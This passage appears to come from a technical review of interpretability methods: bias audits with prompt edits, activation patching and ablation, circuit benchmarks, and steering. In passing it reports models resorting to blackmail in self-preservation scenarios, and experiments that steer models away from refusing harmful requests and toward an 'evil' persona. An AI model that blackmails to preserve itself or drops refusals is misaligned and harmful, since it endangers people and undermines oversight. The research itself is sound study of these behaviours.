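Im and colleagues used prompts that described real moral disputes and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Adding the suggestion "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They found explicit acknowledgments of the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses. These rates aren't comparable with Young's, because they include responses in which the suggestion may not have changed the answer.

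### Edits that change several things at once

Audits for discrimination often use names. The researcher gives a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, one typically White and one typically Black, and compares the decisions. But names convey more than race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the social class suggested by the names they used was correlated with race. They therefore describe any disparity as a response to everything a name conveys.

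One remedy is to signal the same property in several ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, did this with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race by a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue shifted the answers to individual prompts from those given without a cue. If the models were responding to race as such, different cues for the same race should have caused similar shifts. But the shifts for one race under different types of cue had an average correlation of about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 for Black and White users under the same type of cue, so the type of cue mattered more than the race. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the racial difference depended on the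 cue.

Any edit to an input also changes its wording, and models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%). They recommend comparing every edit with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the tokens, because longer paraphrases change more answers. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none involved gender.

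The paraphrase test measures whether a gender swap matters more than rewording, so finding no difference doesn't show that gender has no effect. Some paraphrases also change the meaning slightly, which makes a gender effect harder to detect. The test also counts changed answers without considering their direction. If paraphrases shift answers toward and away from treatment equally often, while swapping "he" for "she" always shifts them away, the two edits could change the same number of answers even though only the gender swap is discriminatory.

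Yang and colleagues use a regression to measure the direction in which an edit shifts a model's answer. They tested it on Qwen3-32B, which had to classify 4,472 biographies as those of professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of that size to change its answer. The regression can therefore detect a bias even when it rarely affects the final answer.

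Audits that compare more than two groups need another correction, because the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of groups, even when the scores differ only by random noise. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.13σ for two draws and 2.53σ for six, a ratio of about 2.25. Morla and colleagues gave models sets of six profiles that were identical except for the names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they divided this gap by the typical difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as a substantial disparity, although noise alone would produce about 2.25. After the correction, they found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, in which names typical of White men received the lowest scores.

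Some apparent biases disappear in better-controlled tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which reviews such audits as part of a wider study, describes a preregistered replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the replication's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much as the applicants' names did.

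### Unusual text

An edit can also produce text that nobody would write. A native speaker checked 100 sentences produced by Amini and colleagues' algorithm and found only 73 grammatical. Others were grammatical but strange, such as the Spanish for "The man gave birth to 6 babies", which the algorithm made from a sentence about a woman. Anyone can type such a sentence, so the activations it produces are reachable, but they may be far from those that ordinary text produces.

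Edits sometimes have to produce odd sentences. For example, words about childbirth nearly always accompany feminine nouns, so only an odd sentence can separate grammatical gender from that context. But an effect that appears only in odd sentences is weak evidence about ordinary use. Native speakers can catch ungrammatical edits, and Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that change several variables or whose effects look arbitrary.

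The problem is more serious when researchers edit a model's reasoning, for example by deleting a step, cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, because the model then has to continue from words it might never have written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that removing steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether wrong reasoning misleads it. The two tests can give different results, because a model could manage without a correct step and still follow an incorrect one.

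Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that handwritten changes to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions. They prefer to let the model write many continuations and select those with the desired property, so that the new text is something the model would say. They also used resampling to study scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model committed blackmail, even though they read like a motive.

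### Dependence and representation

Even a clean edit in natural text does not show which mechanism a network uses. Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that different mechanisms can respond similarly to the same edits. The four small networks with identical activations are an extreme case. Kim and Kim propose combining edits that preserve the relevant concept with edits that change it. In a visual puzzle, for example, changing the colours should preserve the solution rule, while changing the relation between the shapes should alter it. Using both kinds of edit can rule out a model that only reacts to colour, but two different mechanisms that both track the relation would still pass.

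If replacing one name with another changes a network's hiring decision, the decision depends on the name. This does not show that the network represents the applicant's race and uses that representation, because it might be responding to social class, to how common the name is, or to particular names it encountered in training. The results of Tonneau and colleagues make it seem doubtful that a single internal variable for race explains the effects of all their cues, since such a variable should have produced more similar shifts.

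The converse inference also fails, as with the components in Pythia-70M that mark plural nouns but don't affect the verb. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the same point about a model that associates a surname with an elite university but may not favour applicants with that surname. Evidence that a model represents something can also be misleading. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to read grammatical gender from a model's representation of a whole sentence, with more than 90% accuracy. On data that included the edited sentences, accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance. The classifiers had apparently relied on other words that tend to go with one gender.

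Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading activations and asked it to predict whether particular prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included an explicit statement that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

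Researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out where an influence travels. After establishing that their suggestion affected the responses, Im and colleagues replaced the activations at the question's tokens and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, with those from the run with the other prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the difference in next-token probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. In some comparisons, that was several times as much as patching the same number of random tokens recovered. Part of the suggestion's influence therefore passed through line breaks and punctuation, which a person reading the reasoning would have no reason to check.

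## Patching and ablating with values the network itself produced

Activation patching was used to trace part of a suggestion's influence to line breaks and punctuation. The standard test case for the method is the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where "Mary" is the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The best-known explanation of this behaviour is a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. This circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

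### A patch from start to finish

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the experimenter has to choose two inputs, a place in the network, and a score. For name completion, the second input might be "When Tom and Lucy went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", in which no name occurs twice. The usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where logits are the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. Taking the difference cancels any change that raises both logits by the same amount.

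The experimenter runs both prompts and compares the scores. If the gap between them, the total effect, is close to zero, a patch has nothing to recover. Otherwise the experimenter patches each of the 144 heads, one at a time, from the second run into the first and ranks the heads by recovery fraction.

Either prompt can serve as the base. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses *noising* for patching values from the altered prompt into the original one, to see what breaks the behaviour, and *denoising* for patching values from the original prompt into the altered one, to see what restores it. The two can give very different results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, noising L9H9, one of the heads that copy a name to the output, lowered the score by an average of 0.294 over 1,000 pairs of prompts, while denoising it raised the score by an average of 2.575. L9H9 ranks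 twelfth among the 144 heads by noising and first by denoising.

### Zero, average or another input's value

In an ablation, the experimenter also has to choose what replaces the original value. Suppose a head outputs 11 after a singular subject and 9 after a plural one, and the later layers work properly only when this number is near 10.

In a singular sentence, zero ablation changes the value from 11 to 0. The output may collapse even if changing 11 to 9 would barely affect it. Zeroing tests whether the network works without any of the head's output, including the constant part. Mean ablation sets the value to 10, which keeps the constant part and tests whether the network depends on what the head adds about this sentence.

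Resampled ablation replaces the head's value with its value on another input. If that input is the plural partner of the sentence, the value becomes 9 and the experiment is an ordinary patch, which tests whether the difference between the two sentences passes through the head. If the other sentences are chosen at random, the average result shows how much worse the output gets when the head carries information about the wrong sentence.

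In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is a unit's default value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Mean ablation can also set neurons to a combination of values they never take. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean can be the centre of the circle. A resampled value is one that the component takes on some input, but combining it with the rest of the base run can still create a state that no input produces.

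### The pair decides what a patch can find

A patch can only reveal parts whose activations differ between the two runs. Swapping Mary and John throughout the prompt, for example, leaves a repeated name in both versions. Heads that detect repetition then contribute little to the difference, even if the model relies on them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that when such pairs are used for noising, none of the circuit's four "induction" heads, which help detect the repeated name, rank in the top 26. One of them ranks second when the altered prompt has three different names.

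How the prompt is corrupted can also change which layers look important. In earlier work on factual recall, which added random noise to the prompt's representation, patching showed a clear peak around layer 16 in the blocks that process each token separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that this peak was no longer noticeable when experimenters replaced words with other words instead, but it does not conclude that the results with noise were illusory.

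Because the pair matters this much, researchers can design it to separate rival explanations. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) did this to study how language models keep track of which things belong together. The base prompt stated in four clauses that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asked what Tim loves. A model could find "tea" through what the paper calls a positional mechanism (using the clause's position, fourth), a lexical mechanism (using the word "Tim" in the question to find the clause containing it) or a reflexive mechanism (using a direct pointer to the word "tea" that the model set up earlier).

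No ordinary prompt of this kind separates them, because all three lead to the correct answer. The source prompt therefore rearranged the facts, so that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asked what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used whole-state patching at the last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

| What the patch carries over | Answer in the base prompt |
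|---|---|
| Position: "second clause" | jam |
| Word in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

Earlier studies, which often used only two or three clauses, had mostly supported the positional mechanism. With 20 clauses, it determined the answer by itself only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the predicted position, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms supplied more precise information. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

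Because "pie" was also the correct answer to the source prompt, the patch might have carried over a finished answer instead of a pointer. The researchers therefore made a second set of pairs, in which the source prompt contained "Ann loves cod" and the base prompt didn't mention cod. A finished answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing to point to. Patching at the original layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The result at the later layer also rules out the possibility that the model never outputs things missing from its prompt.

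To test how well the three mechanisms together explain the model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula with one term for each to the patched outputs of Gemma-2-2B. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every clause equal probability. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the need for three mechanisms, because a positional term that allowed for nearby clauses scored between 0.69 and 0.84 by itself, depending on which word in the clause was the answer. But adding the other two terms improved the fit in every case.

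The text of the prompts made the hypotheses predict different answers, and the patch showed which predictions were correct, so telling the hypotheses apart required both kinds of experiment.

### Redundant causes

In the small network that outputs "a or b", both units are 1 when x = 1. Changing either to 0 leaves the other at 1, so the output doesn't change. An experimenter who patches the units one at a time will miss both causes. Mueller compares this to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it.

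Patching in the other direction solves the problem for this network. When x = 0, changing either unit to 1 turns the output on. But this direction fails for the network that outputs "a and b", where changing only one unit to 1 has no effect. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a component's activation where it is active and injecting it where it is not.

Even patching in both directions may miss components that matter. Suppose three units copy x and the output is 1 when at least two of them are 1. Patching one unit never changes the output, whether x is 0 or 1, so the experimenter has to patch two units together to see an effect. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have far more. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, which adds the most useful component at each step. In the three-unit network, however, greedy search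 has no basis for choosing the first unit, because patching any single unit leaves the output unchanged.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components push toward the same answer, their effects usually add up at least partly, so each patch changes the score a little. Researchers may then discard a real cause because its effect falls below their threshold.

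### Later layers that compensate

A backup may also become active only after the main component fails. In the rock example, Suzy's rock now arrives first, and Billy's would have hit the bottle if hers had missed. Removing Suzy's throw still doesn't save the bottle.

Some heads in GPT-2 small behave like this in the name-completion task. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that noising the head L10H2 lowered the score by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 with the main name-copying heads ablated. Another head, L11H2, normally worked against the right answer but supported it after the ablation. The label "backup" is not always reliable, though. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main name-copying heads had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated.

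One remedy is to hold later components at their base-run values, so that they cannot react to the patch. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call these fixed components "witnesses" in *Slaying the Hydra*. Under ordinary noising, the main name-copying heads had an effect of 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74, which reverses their supposed roles. When the researchers averaged over many choices of components to patch and hold fixed, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

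Holding later heads fixed blocks their compensation, but it can also block part of the route by which a component normally affects the output. In tests on five tasks, holding all eligible later heads fixed produced worse circuits for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B on all three measures. For Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits were more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. Training on sets of heads, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, helped in all three models.

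### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

The large difference between the two effects of L9H9 has a precise explanation. Let Y(m, r) be the score when the component's value comes from run m and everything that bypasses the component comes from run r. Write 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. Then

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0),

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1),

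interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

For L9H9, the interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. A negative interaction, as in the "a or b" network, means that the component matters less when the rest of the network already has the original prompt's information, while a positive one, as in the "a and b" network, means that it matters more.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K.

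Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the runs. The bound grows as the activations on the two prompts differ more. If the later layers respond linearly, K is zero and the two directions agree.

The experiments fit this pattern. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.996 for agreement sentences that differ in one word, 0.919 for name completion with swapped names, and 0.509 for name completion with three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was only 0.15, so the ranking from patching in one direction barely predicts the ranking from the other.

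Very similar prompts keep the interaction small but can hide mechanisms. For example, swapping the two names hides the heads that detect repetition. Ranking heads only by denoising removes the interaction from the estimate but misses heads that depend on the rest of the circuit. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising. The altered prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone has little effect.

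Predicting interactions from single patches doesn't work well either. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to their single-patch results for pairs of heads and used it to predict the interaction between the two heads. The typical error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting no interaction would have given an error of 0.010.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* recommends reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. For a single component, this takes no extra measurements, because patching in both directions already gives the four scores. Reporting interactions is harder for a group of components, because every subset can have its own interaction. Ablating the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit supported the correct name when the circuit was intact but pushed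 toward the wrong name when it was ablated.

### How benchmarks score the methods

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores a circuit by patching everything outside it with values from the paired input:

faithfulness = (s_circuit − s_none) ÷ (s_full − s_none).

Here s_circuit is the score with only the circuit left unpatched, s_full is the score of the intact model, and s_none is the score with every component patched. MIB evaluates each method's circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and summarizes the results with two metrics. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

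CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may favor the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, for example if it leaves out heads that make the wrong name more likely. CMD counts this excess as an error, so it is better suited to explaining what the model does.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Many such methods avoid patching every connection separately and use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. These are some of the CPR scores:

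| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Gradient-based estimate (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of four methods (Hybrid-Ens) | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Exact patching did worse than the estimate in two of the three tests. This could happen if connections interact, because the strongest individual connections need not form the best group. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding connections whose effects changed sign when it resampled the training data. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure.

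The choice of replacement values also mattered. For name completion in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used values from the paired input and 0.29 when it used averages. However, MIB also scores circuits with paired values, so it may favour methods that use them. On InterpBench, a separate set of test networks, the version with averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73 on a measure where higher is better.

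Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that faithfulness shows only that a circuit can support a behaviour, not that the model needs the circuit. They also patch the circuit itself, measure the damage to the task, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. Across 15 combinations of model and task, their set-based method scored 0.65 for damage and 0.48 after the subtraction, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for ranking heads by single-head noising. Considering sets added little on average, even though single patches can mislead. The set-based method helped more in the worst case (0.21 compared with 0.12 after the subtraction), and for Llama-3.1-8B it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

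A learned method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks above or below the set-based method depending on the measure. Across MIB's 12 combinations of model and task, it had a higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. It did far worse on CMD, which penalises overshooting, with a total 1 − CMD of 1.0, compared with 9.1 for the set-based method.

All these scores are about locating a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks have largely neglected the next step, explaining what the components do. MIB's second track partly addresses this by testing whether part of an activation vector encodes a named variable, but most of the methods entered in it learn which directions to patch.

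### What positive and null results support

If patching a head recovers 40% of the total effect, the head's output carries information that can shift the score by that much, for these pairs of inputs and with the rest of the network in the base run's state. Other heads may carry the same information, so the shares need not add up to 100%. The head may also have copied the information from an earlier layer, so the result doesn't show that the head computed it. The experimenter has to test other sentences before claiming that the head matters in them.

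A null result is harder to interpret. It may be due to redundancy, compensation or the choice of score. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component can strongly affect another without changing the network's final output.

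Measuring the effect on an intermediate activation can reveal such a component. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the published circuit did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of the model's output, and found upstream features that respond to particular numbers, to lists of numbers and to increasing sequences.

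If patching parts one at a time reveals no effect, the experimenter can conclude only that no single part had a measurable effect on the chosen score for these input pairs and this direction of patching.

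## Activation states that no input produces

A patch can combine activations that no single input produces together. A state is *reachable* if some input produces it exactly, and *off-distribution* if it is far from the states that ordinary inputs produce.

An input such as "zq the the 7 vvx" probably produces a state far from those that ordinary text produces. Conversely, changing one activation of an ordinary state in its twelfth decimal place will usually create a state that no input produces, even though the two states are almost identical.

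### Mixing two natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues explain in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how patching can leave the set of natural states even when every number comes from a natural run. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). The base state is (0, r) and the source state is (r, 0), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first number from the source into the base gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

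√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

The patched state is therefore outside the disc. The same patch stays inside if the starting states are (0, r/2) and (r/2, 0), ending about 0.71r from the center. In a ball with more dimensions, r√2 is still the furthest a patch from a single source can reach, because the copied numbers and the remaining ones each contribute at most r² to the squared distance.

They also prove a general theorem. Call a set of states patch-closed if copying any selection of coordinates from one member into another always gives a member of the set. A set M has this property exactly when

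M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

where Iᵢ is the set of values that coordinate i takes. In other words, every value of one activation must occur together with every combination of values of the others.

To see why, we can pick any values t₁ from I₁, t₂ from I₂, and so on. The set has a member with t₁ as its first coordinate, a member with t₂ as its second, and so on. We then start with the member that has t₁ and copy in t₂, then t₃, and so on through t_d. If the set is patch-closed, it contains every result along the way, including the final state (t₁, t₂, …, t_d). If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

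The activations in a layer all depend on the same input, so there is little reason to expect every combination of their values to occur. The four small networks are an extreme case because their natural states are only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which leaves out half of the possible combinations. Steering can move activations much further from their natural states than patching can, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

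### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the shift for three methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They repeated an earlier experiment on how a language model keeps track of which things belong together, using 100 contexts and every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the altered activations with those that occur when the items are swapped in the text itself.

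For the second method, they used a sparse autoencoder to encode and reconstruct 2,000 lists of activations from layer 25 of the same model. For the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), they compared 1,000 patched lists with natural ones.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. They subtracted the distance between two sets of natural activations, since these also differ somewhat. All three methods moved activations away from the natural distribution, even though mean-difference patching and DAS controlled the model's behaviour well in the earlier experiments. The sparse autoencoder moved them before anyone edited a feature, because its reconstruction is approximate.

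These distances do not measure whether any input can produce a given activation state, and a large distance does not necessarily affect the output. It is also unclear how to compare the methods, since the experiments used different layers and tasks.

Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by changing the training of DAS to penalise the distance between patched states and natural states in which the variables have the values that the patch is supposed to set. In a simulated layer with ten classes, training on this penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007. The patched network gave the predicted output in 99.9% of cases, compared with 99.7% under the usual training.

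Across 30 training runs, patches that stayed closer to natural states during training also worked better on classes not used in training, and distance from natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three different training objectives, which could have affected both distance and accuracy. The researchers caution that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

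### A patch that works through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate by hand. A layer receives four activations, h₁ to h₄, and computes three more:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds up the three results and chooses class A if the total is above zero, or class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average of the B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference vector from B to A is

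δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding δ to the B states gives the last two rows of this table:

| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
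| B, case 2, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both patches change the class from B to A, as intended. But in case 1 the change goes entirely through u₃, which is zero in all four natural states. An experimenter looking only at the output might conclude that δ had activated the network's usual way of identifying A.

The patch works through the silent unit only in case 1, although Grant and colleagues describe it that way in general. In case 2, the change goes through u₁, which is also the only active unit in the first natural A state. A ReLU layer applies one fixed linear formula as long as the same units stay active, so this patched state gets its total from the same formula as a natural A state.

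As a check, they also suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. The total then falls to zero, and they conclude that the original change depended on leaving the natural range. However, both patched states move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the check also cancels the change that went through u₁. This point is the average of the two A states and the only point on the line with a total of zero, and the network puts it in class B. Checking which units are active works better in this example.

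A patch can also recover the whole effect through a variable that never affects the output on natural inputs. In another of their examples, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1, so the recovery fraction is 100%. Patching h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

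### Changes that later layers ignore

An intervention can move activations outside their natural states without affecting later computation. Suppose the next layer uses two activations only to compute h₁ − h₂. Adding 1 to both doesn't change the result. Directions that leave all of a layer's results unchanged make up its null space, and moving along them doesn't affect anything computed from those results. Similarly, a ReLU outputs zero whether its input is −1 or −100.

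A change can also be harmless because it does not cross a threshold. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of an activation b, and b is 5 when another variable a is high and 1 when a is low. Patching b from a run with low a into a run with high a combines a high a with b = 1, which no input produces. The output stays the same because b is still positive.

Whether a change is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Adding 1 to both activations leaves h₁ − h₂ unchanged, so it doesn't affect a claim about the result. But it changes the contribution of each activation, which could mislead someone studying those contributions.

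### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A patch may seem harmless only because the tests left out the inputs on which it matters. Grant and colleagues call these *dormant behavioural changes*, and illustrate them by adding a third class and a context variable c to their ReLU network. The classes now have these scores:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

The network outputs the class with the highest score, and A wins a tie with B. In the B state of case 1 with δ added, A and B both score 0.25, while C scores c − 0.5. At c = 0 the network outputs A, so an experimenter who tests only that value will see the patch work as intended. At c = 1, C scores 0.5 and wins. None of the four natural states gives C at c = 1, because in those states C can win only if c is above 1.25.

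Researchers cannot test the patch in every context, but they can try it in varied ones and report how far it moves the activations. They can also look directly for hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) tests methods for finding them by planting such pathways in language models.

### Can a prompt produce a steered state?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a steered state almost surely matches the state produced by no prompt at all. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. The steering they consider adds a vector v, scaled by λ, at every token:

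r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + λv.

Here sᵢ is the token at position i, r̃ᵢ is the steered list of activations at that position in one layer, and F is the network's computation up to that layer. To test whether another prompt could produce the same list, they take its natural activations r′ₖ at some position k and write the squared distance as a function of the network's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖r′ₖ − r̃ᵢ‖².

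The prompt matches only if g(Θ) = 0. If the network uses sufficiently smooth functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in such a set. So it is enough to find one choice of weights for which g is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one by hand for each way in which the two prompts can differ. There are countably many possible prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

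They prove this for random steering vectors and for mean-difference vectors, which researchers often use. They also prove that if someone chose v to match another prompt's activations at one token, the activations at the next token would almost surely differ.

The theorem assumes that the nonlinear functions are smooth, such as GELU or tanh, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner at zero. It also assumes that training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of steps. For mean-difference vectors, the example prompts must vary in length, and the prompts in a group must not all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets of examples. But chat models usually wrap every prompt in a template with the same opening tokens, so the condition, taken literally, fails. The conclusion may still hold for these vectors, but the proof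 would need to be adapted.

The theorem also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Consider a model with 2,048 activations per token, each a 16-bit number, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible lists of activations at one token, but about 2³³²¹⁹ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must produce identical lists at their last token. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to the numbers computers use, though this doesn't mean that any prompt matches a steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave this case to future work, although their experiments on a model with 4-bit numbers gave similar results.

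### The search for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues steered three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families away from refusing ten harmful requests, and toward an "evil" persona on ten other prompts. They then tried to recover a prompt from the activations using an existing algorithm called SipIt, which tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activations match, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

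The first token's natural activations depend only on that token, because nothing comes before it. SipIt tried every possible token and found no match, so no prompt of any length can match the steered activations from the first position onward. A prompt might still match them later, after some additional text.

To look for such a prompt, the researchers put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model refused less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The distances did not fall in the other models either. The researchers conclude that the examples and the steering vector work differently. But they measured distance in all directions at once, and many pages of examples change the activations in ways unrelated to refusal. The examples could therefore have moved the activations in the steering direction too,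 and still left them further away overall.

When asked to copy out the steered response, the Llama model did so word for word, but its activations while writing still differed from those under steering. A prompt can therefore produce the same text without reproducing the steered state.

### How close could a prompt come?

The main result is to be expected when prompt length is limited, because there are then only finitely many natural states, and they are isolated points in a continuous space. A vector would have to be chosen very carefully to move one of these points exactly onto another. The same reasoning applies to a random vector a trillionth as long, which would hardly affect the model, so the theorem doesn't show whether a change is drastic or negligible.

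Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt produces nearly the same activations, which would be more useful to know. When they replaced each steered state with that of the closest token, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model behaved as if no one had steered it. This suggests that steering does not imitate another prompt of the same length. But it could also happen because changing a token moves the activations further than the steering vector does.

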